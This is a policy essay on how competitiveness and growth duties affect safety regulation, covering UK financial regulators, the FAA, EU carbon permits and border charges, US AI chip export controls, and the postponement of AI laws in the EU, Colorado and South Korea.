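The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave both regulators a secondary objective of helping the UK economy, particularly financial services, to compete internationally and grow in the medium to long term, as far as their main objectives allow. This is stronger than the 2000 wording, which required the regulators to consider competitiveness but not to act on it. The objective covers rules and general policies, but according to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*, it "doesn't apply to individual authorisation, supervision or enforcement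 decisions". A bank under investigation therefore cannot cite it as a defence, although a general policy can still influence how often supervisors visit and which problems they look for.

Much of the objective's influence comes through paperwork. A&O Shearman's *FCA reports on progress under SCGO* (2025) explains that the Act required annual progress reports for the first two years. The FCA also keeps a log, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective*, that links new rules to the objective and has an entry even for its yearly fees. The Bank of England's internal evaluation, *IEO evaluation of the PRA's approach* (2024), made nine recommendations to the PRA, including that staff throughout the organisation should understand what they had to do to support competitiveness and growth.

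The PRA's third set of measurements, *Accountability of the Prudential Regulation Authority* (June 2026), allows some comparison with the year before.

| Measure | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff supervising banks and other deposit-takers | 287 | 275 |
| Enforcement staff | 30 | 28 |
| Central team | 5 | 43 |
| Total staff | 1,530 | 1,521 |
| New firms' applications decided on time | 85% | 100% |
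| Capital ratio of major UK banks | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Firms agreeing that the PRA makes the UK more attractive for business | 57.3% | 56.4% |

The PRA also deleted 37 reporting templates at the end of 2025, and it estimates that changes made that year cut firms' administrative costs by about £66 million.

The staffing figures are weak evidence of the objective's effect. The PRA does not attribute them to the objective, total staff fell by less than 1%, and the growth of the central team suggests that some of the losses elsewhere were a reorganisation. Banks' capital ratios are also still far above the 2% that the FSA estimated for RBS. But capital ratios do not measure how much effort supervisors put into checking banks, and in 2007 the official ratios made banks look safer than they were. The table also contains no figure for problems that supervisors found or missed. A manager at the PRA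 can see that next year's report will show a slow approval but not an inspection that never took place.

Ministers and Parliament have mostly pushed the regulators to do more for growth and competitiveness. In December 2024 the prime minister wrote to regulators asking for ways to support growth. In June 2025 a House of Lords committee concluded that risk aversion at the FCA and PRA was holding back their competitiveness objective (Linklaters, *House of Lords Committee finds the FCA and PRA have a deeply entrenched culture*). That October the committee challenged the Treasury's response (A&O Shearman, *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report*, 2025). In its own reply to the committee in June 2026, the FCA listed lighter reporting and more streamlined supervision among its achievements (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA and PRA report on progress*, 2026).

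The Treasury has also announced legislation to shorten the deadlines for deciding new firms' applications, from six months to four if the application is complete and from twelve to ten if it is not. The PRA began reporting its performance against the new deadlines before Parliament had changed the law.

The committee may well be right that the regulators were too cautious. Newspapers and politicians blame a regulator when a bank fails, but they rarely notice when a useful business gives up waiting for permission. A growth objective gives officials a reason to care about such businesses. Faster approvals need not make anyone less safe. But the improvement from 85% to 100% is modest evidence, because it rests on only 13 applications in the first year and nine in the second.

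One change since 2023 concerned enforcement. The FCA had proposed to name more firms while it was still investigating them, but it dropped the plan after the Lords committee strongly criticised it. Fairness may explain the decision just as well as competitiveness does, because publicity can ruin a firm that investigators later clear.

### The duty to promote aviation

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) two missions from the start, regulating air travel for safety and promoting the development of aviation, as FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts. Critics attacked this combination after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board.

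Five months later, the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996) made safety and security the FAA's highest priority, but it did not entirely remove the agency's role in promoting aviation. The House had wanted to delete the language on promotion from two sections of the law. The final text deleted it from one section and used the Senate's wording in the other, which added safety to the existing duty to encourage civil aviation.

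The negotiators from the two chambers of the US Congress wrote in their report that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions" and wanted to deal with public perceptions of a conflict. Any later improvement in air safety is therefore poor evidence that promotion had been harmful. The new wording also did not prevent lax oversight. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that the FAA had supervised Boeing badly and had left too much of the safety approval to the company's own employees.

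### The UK growth duty and AI

Many British regulators outside finance have a growth duty under the Deregulation Act 2015. They must consider the desirability of promoting economic growth and whether an intervention is needed and proportionate. The duty applies to the Health and Safety Executive, which inspects workplaces, and since 2024 to Ofcom, which enforces online safety law. Unlike the FCA's objective, it can affect everyday decisions about inspection and enforcement. Under the government's guidance, however, companies cannot use it to excuse breaking the law.

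Britain has no general AI regulator, so these bodies deal with AI where it falls within their existing work. The growth duty might affect whether the Health and Safety Executive inspects a warehouse run by AI-controlled machines, or whether Ofcom investigates a chatbot service. Its effect would be very hard to detect, because regulators rarely publish the investigations they decided not to open.

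The duty to consider growth has much less enforcement to weaken for frontier AI models. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with their developers' cooperation, but it cannot order a developer to test a model or delay a release. In its March 2023 white paper, the government asked regulators to apply a set of AI principles, including safety, but did not put them into law. Regulators were therefore legally required to consider growth but not the AI principles.

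The Labour government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later the government announced a package of security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), the package included changes to existing laws and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

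Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, presented the measures in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), on behalf of the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The latter has to promote industry as well as help manage AI risk, so it has a problem similar to the FAA's old one, although it is a ministry and not an independent regulator.

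On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law to slow frontier AI. He told the BBC that such a law would be "counterproductive" if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). He added that no country could pass one alone. The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and from MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is not something any one country could*, 2026).

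The growth duty binds regulators, not ministers deciding whether to legislate, so Reynolds did not need it to make this argument. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Reynolds was worried about British customers losing access to those developers' products, whereas the usual concern is for a domestic industry. This is a serious objection to a law that tries to slow development, because Britain could lose access while the work continued elsewhere. It is a weaker objection to requiring developers to test models before selling them in Britain, particularly if developers already have to run similar tests for other large markets.

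### Memorandum M-21-06

In November 2020 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-21-06, which instructed US federal agencies to avoid needlessly hampering AI innovation and growth when regulating private companies' use of AI. OMB wrote that "forbearing from new regulation may be appropriate in some cases", and that agencies should consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. Agencies also had to publish plans describing their powers over AI and any rules they intended to make.

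By October 2024 only 12% of the agencies covered had published the plan M-21-06 called for, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford University study. By comparison, 86% of large agencies filed the documents that a later memorandum required about their own use of AI, though the two figures cover different groups of agencies, and large ones have more staff to write plans. M-21-06 was also badly timed, because a new president took office two months after OMB issued it. Agencies that ignored it faced no penalty.

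The missing plans show that OMB did not enforce its own reporting requirement, but not whether agencies followed the instruction to hold back. An agency that never considered regulating AI and one that dropped a draft rule because of the memorandum would have left the same record: no plan and no rule. A published plan would not have proved restraint either, since an agency could use it to announce new regulation.

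OMB reviews major draft rules before most agencies can issue them, and it could use M-21-06 to question those rules. It had no comparable occasion to ask why an agency had not written a rule. The memorandum left existing safety duties in force, and companies could not sue under it. Unlike the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, it was addressed only to federal agencies. If it reduced enforcement, it most likely did so by discouraging agencies from writing rules that their inspectors could later have enforced.

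## Relief for industries exposed to foreign competition

Some rules spare companies part of a cost if their industry passes a test of exposure to foreign competition. The test can be reduced to a few published figures, and the choice of figures then largely decides who gets relief. British regulators with a growth duty, by contrast, have to judge for themselves how much weight to give industry. The European Union's carbon market has used a competition test since 2009, and American controls on AI chips have a much vaguer one.

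### Free permits in the EU carbon market

The EU caps greenhouse gas emissions from power stations, factories and some transport. Companies must hand in one permit for each tonne they emit, and the number of permits falls every year. The cap and the duty to hand in permits serve as the safety duty in this example.

At first most companies got their permits free. The EU planned to auction far more of them from 2013, but heavy industry objected that customers would switch to foreign producers that paid nothing for carbon. Emissions would then move abroad with the factories, which is known as carbon leakage. The EU agreed to keep giving free permits to sectors at significant risk. A sector qualified in either of two ways:

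- its carbon cost was at least 5% of its gross value added and its trade intensity was above 10%
- either figure was above 30%

Gross value added is roughly a sector's sales minus what it buys from other businesses. The carbon cost included permits for the sector's own emissions, at an assumed €30 a tonne, and the resulting rise in its electricity bills. Trade intensity was the sector's imports from and exports to countries outside the EU, divided by its turnover plus those imports.

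According to *Results of carbon leakage assessments for 2015-19 list* (2014), natural gas extraction qualified solely because of its trade intensity, which was 41.6%. Its carbon cost was 0.8% of value added, far below the 5% threshold. Stone quarries had almost twice the carbon cost but did not qualify because their trade intensity was 28.1%.

| Sector | Carbon cost | Trade intensity | Qualified for 2015–19 | Score under the later test |
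|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas extraction | 0.8% | 41.6% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Hard coal mining | 1.5% | 58.9% | Yes | 0.29 |
| Stone quarrying | 1.5% | 28.1% | No | 0.14 |
| Lignite mining | 6.6% | 1.5% | No | 0.03 |

For 2021–30 the EU replaced the thresholds with a single score, which is trade intensity multiplied by kilograms of carbon dioxide emitted per euro of value added. A sector qualifies automatically if its score is above 0.2. The last column of the table estimates this score from the older figures. For gas extraction, a carbon cost of 0.8% at €30 a tonne implies emissions of about 0.27 kilograms per euro. Multiplying that by the industry's trade intensity of 0.416 gives 0.11, so gas extraction would no longer qualify automatically on the same figures.

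Regulators set an emissions benchmark for each product based on the cleanest 10% of plants. A plant in a listed sector got free permits for all of its benchmark emissions, and its owner did not have to show that it had lost any customers to foreign rivals. Other plants got free permits for 80% of their benchmark emissions in 2013, falling to 30% by 2020. For a plant with benchmark emissions of 100,000 tonnes, the difference in 2020 was 70,000 permits, worth €2.1 million at €30 each, before a small adjustment that applied to all plants.

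### Did the permits go to firms that might leave?

In *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (2013), Martin, Muûls and colleagues tested the criteria by telephoning managers at 761 manufacturers in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and the UK. They asked whether carbon pricing would force the company to move production abroad or close the site. Interviewers scored each answer from 1 (no harm) to 5 (complete closure), with 3 meaning a loss of at least a tenth of production or jobs. Managers did not know they were being scored, and interviewers knew nothing about the company beyond its contact details.

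The average score was 1.87, or 2.14 for companies already in the carbon market. Glass, cement, iron and steel were among the most vulnerable industries, but no industry's average company expected to close and leave Europe. Companies in sectors with higher carbon costs were more likely to expect losses. Overall trade intensity was not significantly related to the scores, even though most sectors on the list had qualified through trade.

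Managers also said how their answer would change if the company got free permits for 80% of its emissions. For most companies it would not change, because some were staying anyway and others had problems that permits would not solve. The companies most likely to leave are not always the ones that permits would persuade to stay. The researchers therefore argued that permits should go to the companies whose decisions they would affect, with more weight for those with many jobs or high emissions.

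The EU's rules for 2013–20 gave away permits for about 52% of the emissions in the study. The researchers estimate that the EU could have given away 1.6% without increasing the expected loss of jobs, or 13% without increasing the expected leakage of emissions. With sampling error, those figures might be as high as 7% and 22%. Alternatively, the EU could have given away the same number of permits and cut the share of jobs at risk from 6.9% to 2.9%. The version that Martin and colleagues (2014) published in the *American Economic Review* has the same main result, that better targeting would more than halve the risk to jobs at no extra cost.

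These estimates depend on what managers expected in 2009 and on the researchers' assumption about how likely a company with each score was to leave. They treated a score of 3, for instance, as a 10% chance. Some outside evidence supports the scores, since employment responded less favourably in sectors with higher scores when domestic energy prices rose above foreign ones. But a regulator could not simply repeat the survey and hand out permits based on the results, because companies would soon learn to say they were about to leave.

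Martin and colleagues therefore also tried rules based on facts a regulator can check. Sharing out permits by past emissions and number of employees cut the job risk to 4.6%, but did not significantly reduce the risk of emissions moving abroad. Ending the exemption for trade-exposed sectors whose carbon cost was below 5% would have raised about €3 billion a year at a carbon price of €30 a tonne, or €0.5 billion at €5, which was closer to the market price at the time. Narrowing the trade test to trade with less developed countries such as China would also have helped, because that was a better sign of vulnerability than trade in general.

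The score for 2021–30 addressed part of this criticism by including emissions for every sector. Even so, the European Commission's *Carbon leakage* lists 63 sectors and sub-sectors covering about 94% of industrial emissions in the market. Dropping sectors with low emissions shortens the list but takes few permits away from industry, because the heaviest emitters hold most of them.

This relief has been expensive, but it has not raised the cap. A factory with free permits can still sell any it does not need, so it gains by cutting emissions. *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026) cites a Commission figure that emissions in the covered sectors have halved since 2005. An AI law that excused developers from testing because they faced foreign competition would have no equivalent of the cap, so other developers would not test their models more thoroughly to make up for those that were excused.

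### The border charge

The EU is replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism. Suppose a tonne of steel costs €600 to make anywhere in the world and emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and permits cost €75 per tonne emitted. A European producer that has to buy its permits spends €750, while a foreign producer spends €600. Free permits close the gap by bringing the European cost back to €600. The border charge instead raises the cost of the import to €750, so the EU can protect its producers without weakening the standard and still make them pay for every tonne they emit. The charge is lower for cleaner steel, and importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad.

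The charge has applied since January 2026 to EU firms that import more than 50 tonnes of the covered goods, according to the Central Bank of Ireland. These are steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The charge does little for European exporters, since their foreign customers can still buy from producers that pay nothing for carbon. It also doesn't protect European manufacturers that use the covered materials. A European maker of steel parts pays more for its steel, while a foreign competitor can ship finished parts to Europe without the charge.

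On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to narrow that gap. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the charge will cover 417 more goods, made largely of iron, steel or aluminium, from January 2028. The deal, which still needs formal adoption, also includes a process for temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market. This is a new competitiveness qualifier, and its effect will depend largely on how readily officials accept that a price rise was unforeseen.

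Industry has been slow to give up free permits. Under existing law, these permits shrink from 2026 and end in 2034 for the sectors covered by the charge. In July 2026 the Commission proposed moving the end to 2038 and restoring 15% of the withdrawn permits from 2028. HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026) notes that industry had asked for a more gradual change. Peter Liese, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, published a draft in September that would also increase free permits, according to Neder's *EU ETS amendments* (2026). The Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) values free permits at tens of billions of euros a year.

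The Commission did attach conditions to the free permits. From 2031, companies would get 80% of them only if they had submitted plans to invest in cutting emissions in the EU, and the other 20% only if they had carried out those plans. Companies that moved activities out of the EU would have to return permits, according to ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets. These conditions are closer to what Martin and colleagues recommended than the old list was, because they tie relief to what a company does. BusinessEurope, an employers' group, complained that the conditions would add bureaucracy.

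The same package would also slow the fall in the cap. The cap now falls by 4.3% a year and is due to fall by 4.4% from 2028, but under the proposal the rate would drop to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. Dwyer reports that the environmental group WWF estimates the proposals would allow an extra two billion tonnes of emissions. Ten governments had told the Commission in March that the carbon market was an "existential risk" to key industries. Industry and governments evidently kept pressing for a weaker standard despite twenty years of free permits and a new border charge.

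### Foreign availability in US export law

Under American export controls, a company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad needs a licence, and the government can refuse one to keep the product from a military rival. If the rival can buy the same thing elsewhere, the refusal costs the American company a sale without protecting anyone. Under their safety policies, some AI companies similarly consider what their rivals already offer.

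The Export Administration Act of 1979 turned this reasoning into a test called foreign availability. An exporter could submit evidence to the Commerce Department that the restricted country could get a product of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. If the department agreed, it had to drop the licence requirement unless the president found that dropping it would harm national security. A president who kept the requirement for that reason had to try to persuade the supplying countries to stop selling the product.

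Exporters sometimes won relief from export controls. In July 1989 the commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, lifted controls on sales of a class of personal computers to the Soviet bloc because other countries were selling comparable machines. The Defense Department objected.

The result of a claim under the 1979 test depends heavily on the words "comparable" and "large enough". Suppose Chinese companies want a million advanced AI chips a year, and Chinese factories can supply 300,000 with half the performance. The claim should fail on both quality and quantity, but it would succeed if officials asked only whether a Chinese alternative was on sale.

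Congress replaced the 1979 law with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the government should use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy". Congress also recognised in the Act that controls imposed by one country alone work less well on products widely available elsewhere. Economic effects can also block a sale, since officials must refuse a licence if the export would significantly harm the US defence industry.

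This duty resembles the one a court used to strike down the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on board elections, but exporters have much less chance of using it in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a chipmaker that thinks officials ignored its losses has to persuade the Commerce Department, the White House or Congress.

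### AI chip rules since January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. Eighteen close partners could buy without a national cap. Most other countries could each import roughly 50,000 top-end chips over three years, or more if their governments made agreements with Washington. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The administration meant the caps to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

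In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", imposed heavy paperwork on companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these reasons was that China could already get equivalent chips, so the decision was not a finding of foreign availability. The department also warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, which would have been the main Chinese alternative.

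Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to fit earlier controls. The administration agreed to allow sales in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the government's measure, in return for 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would consider licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to show, among other things, that American customers would not face shortages and that shipments to China would not exceed half of those to the United States.

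A share of revenue gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, but it is unrelated to whether a chip is dangerous or available elsewhere. The condition on American supply is a competitiveness qualifier that restricts exports, protecting AI developers in the United States at the chipmaker's expense. "Effects on US industry" can therefore be a reason to allow exports or to restrict them, depending on which industry officials have in mind.

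Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper range, which includes the H200, in the three months to late October 2026. It has since stopped shipping them and left them out of its sales forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to close this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the department cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in those countries. All five had faced caps under the diffusion rule, so the administration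 has returned to part of the policy it dropped 18 months earlier, but for far fewer countries.

It is hard to tell how much the argument about industry mattered in that decision. Nvidia's exports were under political scrutiny at the time, and the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales. According to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a week later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was asking who at Nvidia had known about possible compliance failures.

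### Whether chip sales hold a rival back

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales serve American security as well as Nvidia's profits. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with its software, which makes it harder to switch. The sales also pay for American research and take customers from Huawei, which needs revenue and feedback to improve its own chips. And the US government can threaten to cut off a country that depends on American chips. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, quotes experts who say American pressure could speed up China's move to domestic chips. The newspaper has an interest in discouraging controls, but the prediction is reasonable.

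Opponents answer that computing power is one of the main things Chinese developers lack. A chip sold today can train a model that helps with cyberattacks or weapons, regardless of how Huawei's sales change over the next five years. China's government is also trying to end the dependence that the sales are supposed to create. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale, and it supports domestic chipmakers whether or not Nvidia is selling.

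Much of the disagreement depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacks customers, each Nvidia sale partly replaces a Chinese chip and slows Huawei down. If its suppliers' factories are at full capacity, Huawei will sell everything it makes anyway, and each Nvidia chip adds to China's total computing power. The dependence argument is then weak, at least until the factories expand.

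Chinese buyers apparently did not find domestic chips an adequate substitute in 2026. They spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on a range Nvidia had introduced in 2022, and some rented newer chips abroad. Familiar software may explain part of that demand, but the demand is hard to reconcile with a claim that enough comparable chips were available in China. Renting also fits the dependence argument better than buying, because the chips stay outside China and the owner can end access at any time. An administration that mainly wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent would have had good reason to restrict sales and leave renting unrestricted.

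## Postponing AI rules to ease burdens on industry

The European Union, Colorado and South Korea have each passed a broad AI law and then postponed part of it. Postponing a safety duty keeps it in the statute with a later start date and gives relief to every company it covers, including those with no foreign rivals. By contrast, the EU gave its most generous free carbon permits only to sectors that passed an eligibility test.

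### The EU AI Act's allowances for innovation

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages over three years. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. Most of its detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are standalone systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps run a power grid, and others are safety components of products such as lifts and toys. A company that sells a high-risk system must control its risks, train it on suitable data, document how it works, allow for human oversight and assess it before sale.

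Lawmakers put competitiveness qualifiers in the Act from the beginning. The first recital combines "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights" with "supporting innovation", and Article 1 lists "measures to support innovation", with a focus on small firms and start-ups. These are statements of purpose, but the wording on fines has more practical force because countries must consider small firms' "economic viability" when they impose penalties. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the limit for a small firm is the lower of the two.

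### From the Draghi report to the omnibus

In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on European competitiveness at the request of the European Commission's president. He warned that excessive regulation was holding back EU companies and pointed to unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). heise online's *Draghi competition report* notes that he praised the ambition behind both laws but feared that their complexity would hurt Europe's AI industry.

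In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission for a "two-year clock-stop" on the Act (Euronews, 2025). Two months later Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, said the first rules had "landed without major complications" but called for a pause in the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". Such a pause could be long, because officials learn little about a rule's drawbacks before companies have to obey it. Draghi also wanted regulators to judge models after release, by their "demonstrated risks". This could work for a hiring tool, because an auditor can find its errors and its maker can correct them, but it is a poor way to regulate a system whose first serious failure could kill people.

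The Commission responded on 19 November 2025 with an omnibus, the EU's name for a bill that amends several laws at once. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the Commission wanted the start date of the high-risk duties to depend on when harmonised standards were available. These are technical specifications that turn broad duties, such as adequate accuracy, into measurable requirements, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Once the Commission had confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for products. Even without that confirmation, the duties would have started by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

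The European Parliament and the EU's governments dropped this trigger and fixed the two latest dates as the start dates. Talks overran in April 2026 because of a dispute about AI in products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but negotiators reached a deal in May. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also changed much besides the dates.

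| | Part of the AI Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Moved | High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Moved | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Eased | Simplified documents and lower limits on fines | Small firms only | Small and mid-sized firms |
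| Eased | Simplified quality management | The very smallest firms | All small firms without partner or linked companies |
| Eased | Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Eased | AI in machinery | AI Act requirements apply directly | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028 |
| Stayed | General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025 | The same duties |
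| Tightened | Banned practices | No specific ban on AI sexual imagery | Two bans from 2 December 2026, on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| Tightened | The AI Office, part of the Commission | Supervises general-purpose models, with loosely defined powers over systems built on them | Sole supervisor of most systems built on a developer's own model and of AI in the largest online platforms, with power to inspect premises and impose fines |

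Mid-sized firms get substantial relief. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines them as firms with fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For such a firm with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties falls from €15 million to €3 million.

The later dates also exempt more systems permanently. The high-risk duties do not cover a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Under the original date, a company launching recruitment software in November 2027 would have had to comply before the launch. Now it can sell the software for years without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The only exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore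 have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make the system safer. The exemption may not last long for frequently updated software, but companies will probably argue with regulators about which updates count as significant.

### Missing standards or competitiveness

Officials gave both practical and economic reasons for the delay. In the regulation's recitals, lawmakers blamed late standards and countries that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities, and said that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) described the omnibus as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness" and then said that the new dates would allow time for standards.

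The lack of harmonised standards was a real problem. Companies are allowed to comply without one, but each then has to guess what the law requires, and regulators in 27 countries may disagree with its guess. If the Act requires an outside assessor, a company cannot comply at all until a government has approved one.

The treatment of general-purpose models also supports the official account. Developers of these models had an EU code of practice to follow by the time their duties began in August 2025, and lawmakers left those duties in place, although the 40 companies had asked for a halt to the Act. But the duties were already in force when the Commission made its proposal, so lawmakers would have had to suspend them, which is harder to defend than delaying duties that had not yet begun.

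The omnibus also proposed removing a duty that did not depend on any technical standard. Since February 2025, companies had been required to make sure their staff understood AI. The Commission estimated that removing this duty would save €222.75 million a year in administrative costs, more than half of the maximum €429.5 million it expected from all its changes to the Act. Delaying the high-risk rules accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. Lawmakers kept a weaker version of the staff duty, so the actual savings will probably be smaller.

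Missing standards also don't explain why lawmakers dropped the trigger. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* points out that the Commission could have used the trigger to start the high-risk regime much earlier. If it had confirmed at the end of 2026 that standards were ready, the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun in mid-2027. With fixed dates, companies have until December even if the standards arrive early. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for these fixed dates. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the link to standards.

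Fixed dates let companies plan, and they prevent the experts whom companies send to standards committees from delaying the law by drafting slowly. The Commission's plan already limited the risk of such delay, though, because the duties would have started by the same dates even without any standards.

The Commission did not assess the impact of its amendments because it considered them "technical in nature". It therefore estimated what companies would save, but not the harm people might suffer during 16 more months without the rules. Lawmakers could also have delayed only the duties that need standards, and not others such as a company's duty to tell its workers that it is using a high-risk system.

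Critics took the competitiveness explanation for granted. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) quotes a Commission official's reply that "Simplification is not deregulation". Niestadt reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights", while Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE found the longer timetable reasonable. Critics won some changes. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems in high-risk categories that the companies themselves judge to be low-risk. Lawmakers restored a simpler version of that requirement.

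Some delay was probably unavoidable because the standards were late, but the competitiveness agenda better explains why lawmakers chose the latest dates available and weakened other duties at the same time.

### Colorado's two delays

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required companies to take care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

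Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in early 2025. That August they moved its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, Government Technology reported. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*). The order came in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, which the US Justice Department had joined on xAI's side. Four days after the order, legislators introduced a replacement, which passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. Polis signed it on 14 May, so the original law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026).

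The replacement drops the duty of care against discrimination. Hunton's *Colorado AI Act Amended and Effective Date Delayed* reports that companies using AI no longer have to run risk-management programmes or assess a system's impact, and that the state's attorney general will receive fewer reports. The remaining duties mostly concern transparency and the rights of the person affected, including a chance to appeal. The new law is stricter in one respect, because the state must now write detailed rules, which used to be optional. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

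Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the bill's main sponsor, told reporters that "everybody lost and everybody won" and that the protections were "not as much as I would have liked" (KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026)).

Other pressures besides the first delay could have led to the repeal. The governor had doubts from the start, the industry was already lobbying for changes, and xAI could have sued over a law that was in force. But legislators repealed the duties without evidence of what they cost or whether they prevented any discrimination. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply for almost three months before the judge's order, which would have given legislators some of that evidence.

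### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the country postponed the penalties. The Act covers high-impact uses, generative AI and the most capable models. No other country had formally set safety requirements for the most capable models, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

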